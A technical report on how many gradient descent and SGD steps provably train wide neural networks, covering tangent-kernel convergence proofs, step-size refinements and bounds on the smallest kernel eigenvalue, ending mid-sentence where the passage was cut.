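# How many steps gradient descent and SGD need to train a wide neural network, and how the bound depends on width

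## What an iteration bound states, and its place in the test error

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training is the search for weights that make the function's outputs match a list of examples. The usual method is gradient descent, which repeatedly computes the direction in which the mismatch, called the training loss, falls fastest and moves the weights a little that way. An iteration bound is a theorem that gives a number of steps T after which the training loss has provably dropped below a chosen target ε. Most such theorems for neural networks date from 2018 or later, and most require the network to be very wide.

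### The network and the training loop

One hidden layer is enough to show nearly everything. The input x is a list of d numbers. Each of m neurons takes a weighted sum of them, passes the result on if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. The network adds up the neurons' outputs with weights of its own:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣ max(0, wᵣ·x), with r running from 1 to m.

The function max(0, ·) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and m is the width. Deep networks stack L such layers. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, study exactly this two-layer network. They draw each wᵣ from a standard Gaussian, set each aᵣ to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and train only the wᵣ. A sum of m terms with random signs has a typical size of √m, so the factor 1/√m keeps the variance of the untrained output at ½ for any width when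 the input has length 1. The choice of scaling affects the step count.

The data are n inputs xᵢ with labels yᵢ. For the squared loss, Du and colleagues use the sum L(W) = ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², where W collects all the trained weights. Gradient descent repeats

W(k+1) = W(k) − η ∇L(W(k)),

where η is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) picks one training example at random in each step and uses the gradient of that example's loss alone. Mini-batch SGD averages the gradients of a small random subset.

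A step of gradient descent takes much more computation than a step of SGD. Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016), in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, measure computation in epochs, where one epoch is n evaluations of a single example's gradient. Gradient descent takes one step per epoch, and SGD with one example per step takes n. With n = 50,000 examples and batches of 100, mini-batch SGD takes 500. A bound of 10,000 steps therefore means 10,000 passes over the data for gradient descent, 20 for mini-batch SGD, and a fifth of a pass for single-example SGD.

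### Why low training loss needed explaining

If a loss is convex, shaped like a single bowl, gradient descent with a sensible step size cannot get stuck above the minimum. The loss of the network above is not convex, and the ReLU also puts kinks in it. The problem becomes convex if we freeze the wᵣ and train the aᵣ instead. Without convexity, the general theory guarantees only convergence to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero but the loss can be high.

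In practice the training loss often goes almost to zero anyway, even when the labels have no relation to the images. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained networks on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with the labels replaced by random ones. A network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons still reached 99.34% accuracy on the training images. Its test accuracy was 10.61%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. They had not retuned the training settings for the random labels, and across their experiments training took longer only by a small constant factor. Regularity in the labels therefore isn't what makes the optimisation easy.

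The network's size explains part of this. It has about 1.2 million weights for 50,000 training images, and Zhang and colleagues also construct a two-layer ReLU network with only 2n + d weights that can fit any labelling of n points in d dimensions. So weights with zero loss exist, but as Du and colleagues point out, this does not explain why a local search from a random start finds them. The iteration bounds in this report explain that for the networks they cover.

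Some convergence theorems for neural networks show only that the gradient becomes small, which can happen while the loss is still large. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures Beyond the NTK Regime* (2026), for example, proves that training reaches the neighbourhood of a stationary point. Its width condition is much weaker than most, and in one of its cases a single wide block near the output is enough. Before comparing two theorems, it helps to check whether each one bounds the loss or the gradient.

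### Three sources of test error

Low training loss is not the final aim. Write R(f) for the expected loss of a function f on a new example, R̂(f) for its mean loss on the training set, R* for the lowest expected loss that any predictor can have, and F for the set of functions that the network can represent. Let f_T be the network after T steps. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, give the standard inequality:

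R(f_T) − R* ≤ [min R − R*] + 2 max |R − R̂| + [R̂(f_T) − min R̂],

where each minimum and maximum runs over F. The left side is the excess risk. On the right, the first bracket is the approximation error, the shortfall of the best network in F. The middle term is the estimation error (Jiao and colleagues call it statistical), which comes from seeing n examples instead of the whole distribution. It carries a factor 2 because the argument passes from expected loss to training loss at f_T and back again at the best network in F. The last bracket is the optimisation error, and it is the only part that an iteration bound controls.

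In *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, Bottou and Bousquet added this last term to the older two-way split and concluded that, when computing time is the limit, a learner may do better to optimise less accurately and process more examples. If the estimation error is around 0.01, for example, reducing the optimisation error from 0.001 to 0.000001 improves the total by less than 0.001.

Definitions of optimisation error vary a little. Bottou and Bousquet measure it on the expected loss, while Jiao and colleagues measure it on the training loss. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, use a two-way split in which the whole training loss counts as optimisation error. This definition agrees with Jiao and colleagues' for a network that can drive its training loss to zero.

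Width affects all three terms. A wider network represents more functions, so the approximation error falls while the bound on the estimation error tends to rise. The width m also appears in the conditions for bounding the optimisation error. In wide networks, the number of steps T matters beyond the optimisation error, even though the other two terms are defined over all of F. This is because the estimation term is uninformative when F is unrestricted. On random labels, the 512-neuron network has a training error of 0.66% and a test error of 89.39%, so the gap between them is about as large as possible. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) reasons in the opposite direction, arguing that if the effective class of functions were simple, the training error on unpredictable labels would have been high, which it was not.

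Useful analyses therefore replace F with a smaller set, such as the networks that gradient descent can reach from its random start in T steps. The other terms then also depend on T. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bounds the excess risk of deep ReLU networks in regression. One of its error terms, of order m^(−1/3) times a polynomial in L and ηT, measures how far the network has departed from its linear approximation at initialization. At fixed width and step size, this term grows with every step, even as the training loss falls.

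### Reading "if m is at least M"

The typical theorem has this form: if m is at least M, then T steps bring the loss below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The version by Du and colleagues is a good one to practise on. Assume that all inputs have length 1, that no two are parallel, and that the labels are bounded. Let λ0 be the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel, an n × n matrix that describes how training on one example moves the outputs on the others. Take a width m = Ω(n⁶/(λ0⁴δ³)) and a step size η = O(λ0/n²). Then with probability at least 1 − δ, for every k,

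‖u(k) − y‖² ≤ (1 − ηλ0/2)ᵏ ‖u(0) − y‖²,

where u(k) lists the network's outputs on the n training inputs after k steps and y lists the labels.

The probability here is over the random initial weights, with the training set fixed. So δ = 0.01 means that at most one random initialization in a hundred fails on that training set; it is not a failure rate across datasets. For SGD, the probability usually also covers the random choice of examples. A smaller δ increases the width the bound requires, through a factor of 1/δ³ that equals a million at δ = 0.01.

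The required width M does not depend on ε in this theorem, so a single width works for every target ε. Du and colleagues contrast this with an earlier bound by Li and Liang, whose required width grows as a power of 1/ε. At any fixed width, that bound cannot guarantee that the loss reaches zero. In the analysis by Zhou and colleagues, the required width grows with ηT instead. The convergence factor 1 − ηλ0/2 does not depend on the width m, so once the network is wide enough for the theorem to apply, extra width does not change the guaranteed number of steps.

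Finally, the theorem proves that width M is sufficient, but not that it is necessary. Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, shows how far apart the sufficient and necessary widths can be. Zhu proved a similar theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and then calculated the constants. (Zhu writes p for the width and m for the number of examples.) The network has two layers with a smooth activation, tanh, and is trained by gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. For 16 training inputs and δ = 0.01, one condition requires about 2 × 10⁸ neurons to make the initial kernel close to its average. Another requires 2.5 × 10¹⁵ to 5.4 × 10¹⁵ to keep the kernel from drifting during training. The theorem requires both conditions, so M is the larger number.

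That is quadrillions of neurons for 16 examples, while Zhang and colleagues fit almost all of 50,000 random labels with 512 neurons. The two experiments use different activations and algorithms, but those differences don't explain a gap this large. M is this large mostly because the proof needs so much slack. The guaranteed speed, however, is unremarkable. With Zhu's estimates of λ0, between 0.048 and 0.066, the bound on the squared error falls a thousandfold in roughly 210 to 290 units of training time.

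### A logarithm of 1/ε, or 1/ε itself

Suppose each step multiplies the loss by at most 1 − c. After T steps the loss is at most e^(−cT) times its initial value, so T = (1/c) log(1/ε) steps are enough to reduce it to ε times its initial value. Optimisation researchers call this linear convergence because the loss follows a straight line on a logarithmic plot; in machine learning papers it is often called geometric. The bound by Du and colleagues is of this type. If the loss is only known to be at most C/T after T steps, then guaranteeing a loss of at most ε takes C/ε steps. This is a form of sublinear convergence.

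| Target ε | log(1/ε) | 1/ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 1,000,000 |

Halving ε adds a fixed number of steps if the bound grows as log(1/ε), and doubles the number if it grows as 1/ε. The constant factors also matter, because a linear rate with a tiny c can require more steps than a sublinear one at any accuracy needed in practice. At ε = 0.001, for example, a bound of 10,000 log(1/ε) gives about 69,000 steps, while a bound of 10/ε gives 10,000.

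For strongly convex losses, Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal give iteration counts that grow as log(1/ε) for gradient descent and 1/ε for SGD. Each gradient descent iteration evaluates n gradients and each SGD iteration evaluates one, so the totals grow as n log(1/ε) and 1/ε. With n = 50,000 and constants left out, reaching ε = 0.001 takes gradient descent about 345,000 gradient evaluations and SGD 1,000. At ε = 0.000001, gradient descent needs fewer evaluations than SGD, about 690,000 against 1,000,000.

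The choice of loss can also introduce the 1/ε factor, even without sampling noise. Li and colleagues use full gradient descent on the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y f(x))) for labels y = ±1, and get a training loss of order 1/(γ²T) after T steps, up to logarithmic factors. Here γ is the kernel margin, the amount by which a linear classifier on the network's initial gradients separates the two classes. With γ = 0.1, reaching a training loss of ε = 0.001 takes on the order of 100,000 steps.

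### Hidden constants, and sums against means

O(g) means at most some constant times g, and Ω(g) means at least some constant times g. Neither notation specifies the constant, so a condition such as m = Ω(n⁶) cannot give a number of neurons for a particular dataset. Zhu could compute one only because the theorem Zhu used has explicit constants. Some writers also use the notation more loosely than these definitions allow. In the lecture notes *Global convergence of Gradient Descent*, Du and Rangarajan (2022) write m = O(n⁶/ε²) for a width that has to be at least that large.

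A tilde, as in Õ or Ω̃, also hides logarithmic factors, which can be large. Li and colleagues summarise their width condition as Ω̃(L¹⁶/γ⁸), but the full condition contains (log m)⁴, which is about 36,000 at a width m of one million.

Finally, bounds can differ because they define the training loss differently. Du and colleagues sum over the examples, and their bound on the squared error under gradient flow decays as exp(−λ0 t). Du and Rangarajan analyze the same network with the mean loss and get exp(−λ0 t/n). The second rate is slower only because the gradient of the mean is n times smaller. The step size can be n times larger to compensate, so O(λ0/n²) for the sum becomes O(λ0/n) for the mean. With n = 1,000 and λ0 = 0.1, and ignoring constants, step sizes of 10⁻⁷ for the sum and 10⁻⁴ for the mean produce the same sequence of weights.

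The meaning of the target ε also depends on whether the loss is summed or averaged over the examples. With 1,000 examples, a summed loss below 0.001 is a mean loss below 0.000001. Requiring the summed loss, rather than the mean, to fall below 0.001 therefore doubles the logarithm in a log(1/ε) bound, from 6.9 to 13.8, and multiplies the number of steps in a 1/ε bound by 1,000.

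## Counting the steps for the squared loss

Du and colleagues prove their bound by tracking the network's n predictions instead of its weights, whose path is hard to describe directly. The predictions follow an almost linear equation, in which a single n × n matrix, the tangent kernel, determines how fast they change.

### The tangent kernel

Linear regression has the same structure without the complications, and NYU Tandon's *Optimizing wide networks* (2022), a chapter of lecture notes, starts there. The predictions are u = Xw, where the rows of X are the inputs. The loss ½‖y − Xw‖² has gradient −Xᵀ(y − u), so under gradient flow

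du/dt = X dw/dt = XXᵀ(y − u).

Let r = y − u be the residual and H = XXᵀ. Then dr/dt = −Hr, so r(t) = exp(−Ht) r(0). The component of r along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ shrinks like exp(−λt), so the component with the smallest eigenvalue shrinks most slowly.

For a neural network the chain rule gives the same equation, du/dt = H(y − u), with

Hᵢⱼ = ⟨∇f(xᵢ), ∇f(xⱼ)⟩,

where the gradients are with respect to the weights. This H is the tangent kernel. Its entry Hᵢⱼ measures how far a small step that corrects the output on example j also moves the output on example i. Unlike XXᵀ, it changes during training, because the gradients depend on the current weights.

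In the two-layer ReLU network, the gradient of f(xᵢ) with respect to wᵣ is aᵣxᵢ/√m if neuron r is active on xᵢ, and zero otherwise. The signs aᵣ square to 1, so

Hᵢⱼ = (xᵢ·xⱼ) × (the fraction of neurons active on both xᵢ and xⱼ).

A fraction of the neurons does not grow with m. In an infinitely wide network at initialization, it equals the probability that a Gaussian vector w has a positive inner product with both inputs. Only the direction of w within the plane of the two inputs matters, and that direction is uniform over the full circle. If the inputs form an angle θ, the favourable directions fill a wedge of angle π − θ. This gives the closed form

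H∞ᵢⱼ = cos θᵢⱼ · (π − θᵢⱼ)/(2π),

which Wu, Du and Ward (2019), in *Global Convergence of Adaptive Gradient Methods for An Over-parameterized Neural Network*, also write out. Every diagonal entry is ½. The λ0 in the theorem is the smallest eigenvalue of H∞.

Suppose now that the smallest eigenvalue of H stays above λ0/2 throughout training, as it does in a sufficiently wide network because the weights barely move. Then, under gradient flow,

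d‖r‖²/dt = −2rᵀHr ≤ −λ0‖r‖²,

so ‖r(t)‖² ≤ exp(−λ0t)‖r(0)‖². The argument survives if gradient flow trains the output weights aᵣ as well. Training them adds a second matrix to the kernel, with entries (1/m) Σᵣ max(0, wᵣ·xᵢ) max(0, wᵣ·xⱼ). That matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so it cannot slow the decay, and Du and colleagues obtain the same rate.

### One step of gradient descent

Gradient descent takes steps of finite length, and two things can go wrong within a step: a neuron can switch on or off, and the predictions can overshoot. Expand the squared error after one step:

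‖r(k+1)‖² = ‖r(k)‖² − 2r(k)ᵀ(u(k+1) − u(k)) + ‖u(k+1) − u(k)‖².

If no neuron switched, the change in the predictions would be exactly ηHr. To handle the switches, Du and colleagues fix a radius R that no weight vector leaves during training. For each input, they separate the neurons that could switch within that radius from those that cannot. The neurons that cannot switch contribute η(H − H⊥)r, where H⊥ is the part of the kernel due to the neurons that could. The neurons that could switch contribute a vector I₂. Substituting both contributions into the expansion gives four terms.

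| Term | Upper bound, divided by ‖r‖² | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| −2η rᵀHr | −ηλ0 | Progress |
| 2η rᵀH⊥r | 2Cηn²R/δ | Progress wrongly credited to neurons that may switch |
| −2rᵀI₂ | 2Cηn^(3/2)R/δ | What those neurons do instead |
| ‖u(k+1) − u(k)‖² | η²n² | Overshoot |

The first bound restates the eigenvalue assumption. The second and third use the fact that neuron r can switch on input xᵢ only if |wᵣ(0)·xᵢ| < R. This inner product is a standard Gaussian variable, so this happens with probability at most 2R/√(2π), or about 0.8R. There are mn pairs of a neuron and an input, so the expected number of pairs that meet this condition is at most 0.8mnR. By Markov's inequality, the actual number is at most CmnR/δ with probability 1 − δ, for a constant C. Each such pair on input xᵢ can add at most 1/m to each of the n entries in row i of H⊥. Summing over all the entries bounds the norm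 of H⊥ by Cn²R/δ.

A similar count bounds I₂. The gradient for one neuron has length at most √n‖r‖/√m, so a step moves its weight vector by at most η√n‖r‖/√m. The network multiplies the neuron's output by 1/√m, so the step changes the neuron's contribution to a prediction by at most η√n‖r‖/m. Multiplying this by the number of pairs at risk bounds I₂ by Cηn^(3/2)R‖r‖/δ.

If R = cδλ0/n² with a small enough constant c, both switching terms are small fractions of ηλ0. (The discrete-time part of the paper omits the δ, but the inequality needs it, and the gradient-flow part includes it.) The theorem's width condition ensures that the network is wide enough to keep every weight vector within R.

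The overshoot bound assumes that all m neurons move as far as they can. Together they change one prediction by at most m × η√n‖r‖/m = η√n‖r‖, which doesn't depend on the width. Squaring this and summing over n predictions gives η²n²‖r‖².

The first three terms are proportional to η, so changing the step size does not alter the balance between them. Only the overshoot grows as η², and it alone limits the step size. For η²n² to be a small fraction of ηλ0, η must be a small fraction of λ0/n². Choose the constants so that the three harmful terms together use up at most half of the progress, and the result is

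‖r(k+1)‖² ≤ (1 − ηλ0/2)‖r(k)‖².

The proof is by induction. The geometric decay up to the current step limits how far the weights have moved, which keeps the kernel's smallest eigenvalue above λ0/2 for one more step.

Reducing the squared error to ε times its initial value therefore takes at most

T = (2/(ηλ0)) log(1/ε)

steps, rounded up. With η = cλ0/n², this is (2n²/(cλ0²)) log(1/ε), which does not contain m. For an absolute target, replace 1/ε by ‖r(0)‖²/ε. The initial squared error is O(n/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ, so an absolute target adds about log(n/δ) inside the count. That is 11.5 for n = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, more than the 6.9 for a thousandfold reduction itself.

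Even for a modest dataset of n = 1,000 examples, with λ0 = 0.1 and c = 1, reducing the loss a thousandfold takes about 1.4 billion steps.

### Two inputs 60° apart

With two training inputs, every quantity in the bound can be worked out by hand. Take two inputs of length 1 at an angle of 60°. Their inner product is ½, and an infinitely wide network has a third of its neurons active on both. The kernel is

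H∞ = [ 1/2  1/6 ; 1/6  1/2 ],

with eigenvalues 2/3 and 1/3, so λ0 = 1/3. The eigenvector for 2/3 is (1, 1), along which the two errors are equal. The eigenvector for 1/3 is (1, −1), along which they are opposite. Since the inputs are similar, a step that raises one output also raises the other, and the network is slower to learn to tell them apart.

If the kernel stays fixed at H∞, each step multiplies the component of the residual with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ, and its square by (1 − ηλ)². *AdaLoss* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2021) uses the same decomposition for linear regression. At η = 1, the squared error shrinks by a factor of 1/9 per step in the fast direction and 4/9 in the slow one. Reducing it by a factor of a million in the slow direction takes 18 steps, since log(10⁶)/log(9/4) = 17.04. A bound that holds for any labels has to use this slower rate, but if the outputs start at zero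 and both labels are 1, the residual lies wholly in the fast direction and 7 steps are enough.

With the constant c set to 1, the theorem's step size is η = λ0/n² = 1/12. The guaranteed factor per step is then 1 − (1/12)(1/3)/2 = 1 − 1/72, and at that rate a millionfold reduction takes 988 steps.

Most of the gap between 18 and 988 comes from the step size. With η = 1/12, even the fixed-kernel model needs 246 steps. The remaining factor of 4 comes from the proof. In the fixed-kernel model, the slow component is multiplied by (1 − ηλ0)², or roughly 1 − 2ηλ0, at each step. The proof allows the kernel's smallest eigenvalue to fall to λ0/2, which weakens this factor to 1 − ηλ0 and raises the count to 491. It also reserves half of the remaining progress for switching and overshoot, which weakens the factor to 1 − ηλ0/2 and raises the count to 988.

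Even 988 steps is fewer than the proof can guarantee. With c = 1, the overshoot bound η²n² and the progress ηλ0 both equal 1/36, so the bound shows no net progress. The argument needs c below ½, with some room for the switching terms. At c = ¼, the count is 3,972 steps.

### Larger steps

The overshoot bound η²n² is loose because it is derived as if every neuron were active on every input and all n gradients pointed the same way. In the fixed-kernel model, the overshoot is exactly η²‖Hr‖², which is at most η²‖H‖²‖r‖², where ‖H‖ is the largest eigenvalue of H. In the example, ‖H∞‖² is 4/9 and n² is 4. Replacing n² with ‖H‖² would raise the permitted step size from order λ0/n² to order λ0/‖H‖².

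A second improvement comes from comparing overshoot and progress in the same direction. Du and colleagues set the largest possible overshoot against the smallest possible progress. But the directions that overshoot most are also the ones that make the most progress. Since rᵀH²r ≤ ‖H‖ rᵀHr,

−2η rᵀHr + η² rᵀH²r ≤ −η(2 − η‖H‖) rᵀHr,

and for η ≤ 1/‖H‖ the right side is at most −η rᵀHr. So the step size no longer has to shrink with λ0. The effect on the two-point example, with the kernel held fixed, is as follows.

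| Step size | Value in the example | Steps for a millionfold reduction |
|---|---|---|
| λ0/n² | 1/12 | 246 |
| λ0/‖H∞‖² | 3/4 | 25 |
| 1/‖H∞‖ | 3/2 | 10 |

The best constant step size here is η = 2, and training then takes 7 steps. At η = 3 the fast component flips its sign at every step without shrinking, and for larger η it diverges.

Wu, Du and Ward prove this improvement for the ReLU network. Their proof keeps the quadratic term in the form η²H² and permits a step size of order 1/‖H∞‖. The number of steps becomes Õ((‖H∞‖/λ0) log(1/ε)). Since ‖H∞‖ is the largest eigenvalue of H∞, it is at most the sum of the diagonal entries, n/2, so the number of steps is at most of order (n/λ0) log(1/ε).

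Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2019), in *Towards moderate overparameterization*, reach a similar count by a different route. For the ReLU network they prove

‖r(k)‖ ≤ (1 − λ0/(24‖X‖²))ᵏ ‖r(0)‖

at their largest step size, where ‖X‖² is the largest eigenvalue of XXᵀ. Two conventions need translating before anyone compares this with the other bounds. The norm here is not squared, so a millionfold reduction of the squared error means a thousandfold reduction of ‖r‖. Their output weights also have size ‖y‖/√(mn) instead of 1/√m. This multiplies the tangent kernel by ‖y‖²/n, and their step size, n/(3‖y‖²‖X‖²), compensates. In the scaling used by Du and colleagues it is 1/(3‖X‖²). For labels of ±1 the two scalings agree, because ‖y‖² = n.

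The two sharper counts are related by the bound ‖H∞‖ ≤ ‖X‖²/2, which makes ‖H∞‖/λ0 at most half of ‖X‖²/λ0. The bound follows from a lemma of Schur that Oymak and Soltanolkotabi quote, because the tangent kernel is the entrywise product of XXᵀ with a matrix whose diagonal entries are ½. The advantage of ‖X‖² is that it depends only on the inputs and is easy to estimate. For n random directions in d dimensions, with n between d and a constant times d², ‖X‖² is of order n/d and λ0 is of constant order, so the count is of order (n/d) log(1/ε).

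Leaving out constants and the factor log(1/ε), the counts compare as follows for n = 1,000 and λ0 = 0.1.

| Analysis | Step size | Steps | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | λ0/n² | n²/λ0² | 10⁸ |
| Wu, Du and Ward | 1/‖H∞‖ | ‖H∞‖/λ0 | at most 10⁴ |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | 1/‖X‖² | ‖X‖²/λ0 | at most 10⁴ |

Readers who take these exponents from a secondary table should check them against the original papers. *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (Zou and Gu, 2019) gives Wu, Du and Ward's step count as n/λ0 in its introduction, which matches the original, but as n/λ0² in its comparison table. The table therefore overstates the count by a factor of 1/λ0, which is 10 when λ0 = 0.1. Its step counts for the other two papers match the originals.

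The improvement is in order of magnitude, and constants can outweigh it on small problems. For the two-point example, the formula of Oymak and Soltanolkotabi has ‖X‖² = 3/2 and a factor of 1 − 1/108, which gives 743 steps. This is only arithmetic, because their success probability is at most 1 − 2/n, which is zero for n = 2. The 24 in their factor is the product of 3 from the step size and 8 from the slack in the smallest eigenvalue.

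For gradient descent with a constant step size, the count cannot fall much further. In the fixed-kernel model, the top component diverges if η exceeds 2/‖H‖. So if λ0 is less than half of ‖H‖, each step leaves at least a fraction (1 − 2λ0/‖H‖)² of the slowest component's square. If the labels have a substantial part in that direction, the number of steps must grow in proportion to ‖H‖/λ0.

Using the step size 1/‖H∞‖ requires knowing ‖H∞‖, which depends on all n² pairs of inputs. Wu and colleagues avoid this with AdaLoss, an adaptive rule that divides η by a number b and increases b² at each step by an amount proportional to the current loss. If b starts too small, the steps are too long and the error grows, but the growing error raises b. For linear regression, they show that b reaches the safe range after a number of steps that does not depend on ε, and that convergence is linear from then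 on. For the wide two-layer network, they prove that AdaLoss reaches zero loss whatever its settings, which affect only the speed.

### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality

The whole argument can also be phrased in terms of the gradient. Let J be the matrix whose rows are the gradients ∇f(xᵢ), so that H = JJᵀ. The gradient of the summed loss L = ½‖r‖² is −Jᵀr, and therefore

‖∇L‖² = rᵀJJᵀr = rᵀHr ≥ (λ0/2)‖r‖² = λ0L.

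This is a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, meaning that the squared gradient norm is at least a constant times the loss minus its minimum. It rules out stationary points with positive loss, because the gradient can be zero only where the loss is zero. For the mean loss, the constant is λ0/n instead of λ0.

The inequality yields a step count without any reference to predictions or kernels. If the curvature of the loss is at most B, a step with η ≤ 1/B lowers the loss by at least (η/2)‖∇L‖². Combining the two facts gives

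L(k+1) ≤ L(k) − (η/2)‖∇L(k)‖² ≤ (1 − ηλ0/2) L(k),

which is exactly the factor of Du and colleagues. With the kernel held fixed, B is ‖H‖, and the permitted step size is again 1/‖H‖. The ReLU loss has kinks, where no finite B exists, so this short proof does not cover it. The switching terms in the longer proof do the work that the curvature bound does here.

Convexity plays no part in this. Take the smallest possible network with two layers, f = ab, with a single example whose input and label are both 1. The loss is L = ½(ab − 1)². It is not convex: it is zero at (1, 1) and at (−1, −1), but ½ at the origin halfway between them. The tangent kernel is the single number a² + b², and

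‖∇L‖² = (a² + b²)(ab − 1)² = 2(a² + b²)L.

The inequality holds with a positive constant away from the origin but fails at the origin, and gradient descent started there never moves. Similarly, the inequality for wide networks holds in a region around the random start, so a proof has to show that training stays inside that region.

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi prove a general theorem of this form for any model with a squared loss. It assumes that the smallest singular value of J is at least 2α at the start, that the norm of J never exceeds β, and that J changes by at most α/3 within a distance 3‖r(0)‖/α of the start. Then for η ≤ 1/(3β²), each step multiplies the bound on ‖r‖ by 1 − ηα², and the weights never leave that region. The number of steps is (3β²/α²) log(1/ε), where ε is now the target for ‖r‖ relative to its initial value. Applying the theorem to a new architecture requires finding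 α and β and checking the third condition.

Zou and Gu also use a lower bound on the gradient, but they state it in terms of φ, the minimum distance between two training inputs. Their theorem gives a bound of O(n²L² log(1/ε)/φ) gradient descent steps, where L is here the number of hidden layers. For one hidden layer, this is of order (n²/φ) log(1/ε). The comparable earlier result, by Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, was n⁶L² log(1/ε)/φ².

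Zou and Gu conclude that their separation bound beats the eigenvalue bounds, but they first convert those bounds using the guarantee that λ0 is at least a constant times φ/n². Du and colleagues' step count becomes n⁶/φ², and Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's becomes n²‖X‖²/φ. This conversion replaces λ0 with its worst possible value for a given separation. On a dataset with n = 1,000, φ = 0.1 and λ0 = 0.1, ignoring constants, the separation bound n²/φ is 10⁷, while Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's unconverted bound, ‖X‖²/λ0, is at most 10⁴. The separation bound is better only when λ0 is close to its worst possible value.

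## The smallest kernel eigenvalue, and what to do when it vanishes

All the step counts so far have λ0 in the denominator, and the examples assumed a value such as 0.1. We can compute λ0 for a given dataset of moderate size. The closed form for H∞ needs only the angles between the inputs, and finding the eigenvalues of an n × n matrix takes on the order of n³ operations. A general theorem has to cover datasets not known in advance, so it needs a lower bound on λ0 that follows from a simpler property of the inputs.

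### When λ0 is positive

For any list z of n numbers,

zᵀH∞z = E ‖Σᵢ zᵢ 1[w·xᵢ > 0] xᵢ‖²,

where w is a Gaussian vector and the bracket is 1 if a neuron with weights w is active on xᵢ. So λ0 is zero only if some nonzero z makes the sum vanish for almost every w. Du and colleagues rule this out by looking at where the sum jumps. The i-th term changes by zᵢxᵢ when w crosses the hyperplane w·xᵢ = 0, and is constant everywhere else. If no two inputs are parallel, the n hyperplanes are all different, and the i-th one contains a point that lies on none of the others. When w crosses at that point, only the i-th term jumps. The sum has to stay at zero, so zᵢ = 0, and the same argument works for every i.

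Opposite inputs count as parallel here. For example, if the inputs are the six corners of a regular hexagon and their labels alternate between +1 and −1, the label vector is an eigenvector of H∞ with eigenvalue ½ − 1/3 − 1/6 = 0. Extra width does not let a two-layer ReLU network without biases fit these labels, because f(x) − f(−x) is a linear function of x. The three corners labelled +1 are 120° apart, so this difference sums to zero over them, but fitting the labels would require a sum of 6.

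The usual fix is to append a constant 1 to every input and rescale the result to length 1. Two inputs are then parallel only if they were identical to begin with. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) proves its lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue for inputs prepared this way. *Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026) gives the corresponding condition for other non-polynomial activations. Distinct inputs are enough if the network has biases, but without biases no two inputs may be proportional.

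### What the closest pair implies

λ0 can be positive but too small to be useful. Zou and Gu use the lower bound λ0 ≥ Cφ/n² for inputs at least φ apart, where C is a small constant. This bound assumes that all inputs share a fixed positive last coordinate, which excludes opposite pairs. The resulting bound on the number of steps scales as n⁶/φ², so doubling the dataset at the same separation multiplies it by 64, compared with 4 if λ0 stayed fixed.

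There is also an easy upper bound. The smallest eigenvalue of H∞ is never larger than that of the same matrix restricted to a subset of the inputs. For two inputs at a small angle θ, the restricted matrix has smallest eigenvalue

½ − cos θ · (π − θ)/(2π) ≈ θ/(2π).

*Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same argument for an exponential kernel. If two inputs are 0.1 apart, λ0 is below 0.019 regardless of the other data. The subset rule is also useful in practice, because the smallest eigenvalue for a random thousand examples is an upper bound on λ0 for the full dataset.

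The two bounds differ by a factor of order n², and the factor 1/n² in the lower one is often far too pessimistic. Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar (2024), in *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data*, remove it. They train both layers, and they require every pair to be at least φ away from being equal and from being opposite. For d ≥ 3 and a sufficiently wide network, the smallest eigenvalue is then at least a constant times

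φ² / (1 + d log(1/φ)/log d)³,

with no n in it. With d = 10, φ = 0.1 and n = 1,000, and constants left out, this is 7.5 × 10⁻⁶, against 10⁻⁷ from φ/n².

### Random inputs in high dimension

Real inputs are rarely the worst case for the kernel, and random inputs in high dimension give a much larger smallest eigenvalue. If n inputs are drawn uniformly from the unit sphere, the chance that a given pair lies within distance u is of order u^(d−1). There are about n²/2 pairs, so the closest pair is typically about n^(−2/(d−1)) apart. From this, Karhadkar and colleagues show that the smallest eigenvalue is between n^(−4/(d−1)) and n^(−2/(d−1)), up to logarithmic factors. For n = 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the range is as follows.

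| Input dimension d | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| 11 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 101 | 0.76 | 0.87 |

For uniform inputs, the eigenvalue stays of order 1 (again up to logarithms) exactly when d grows at least as fast as log n.

A theorem by Nguyen, Mondelli and Montufar (2020), in *Tight Bounds on the Smallest Eigenvalue of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, covers deep ReLU networks and many other distributions. The inputs must be independent draws with mean zero and length around √d. They must also be concentrated, in the sense that every smooth enough (Lipschitz) function of an input stays close to its mean, with Gaussian tails that do not get heavier as d grows. Gaussian inputs qualify, and so do uniform inputs on a sphere or a hypercube. For infinitely wide layers, the smallest eigenvalue is then at least μᵣ² times a constant times d, which is of order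 1 after rescaling the inputs to length 1. Here r is any even number from 2 up, and μᵣ is a coefficient of the ReLU function that shrinks as r grows. The bound fails with probability at most

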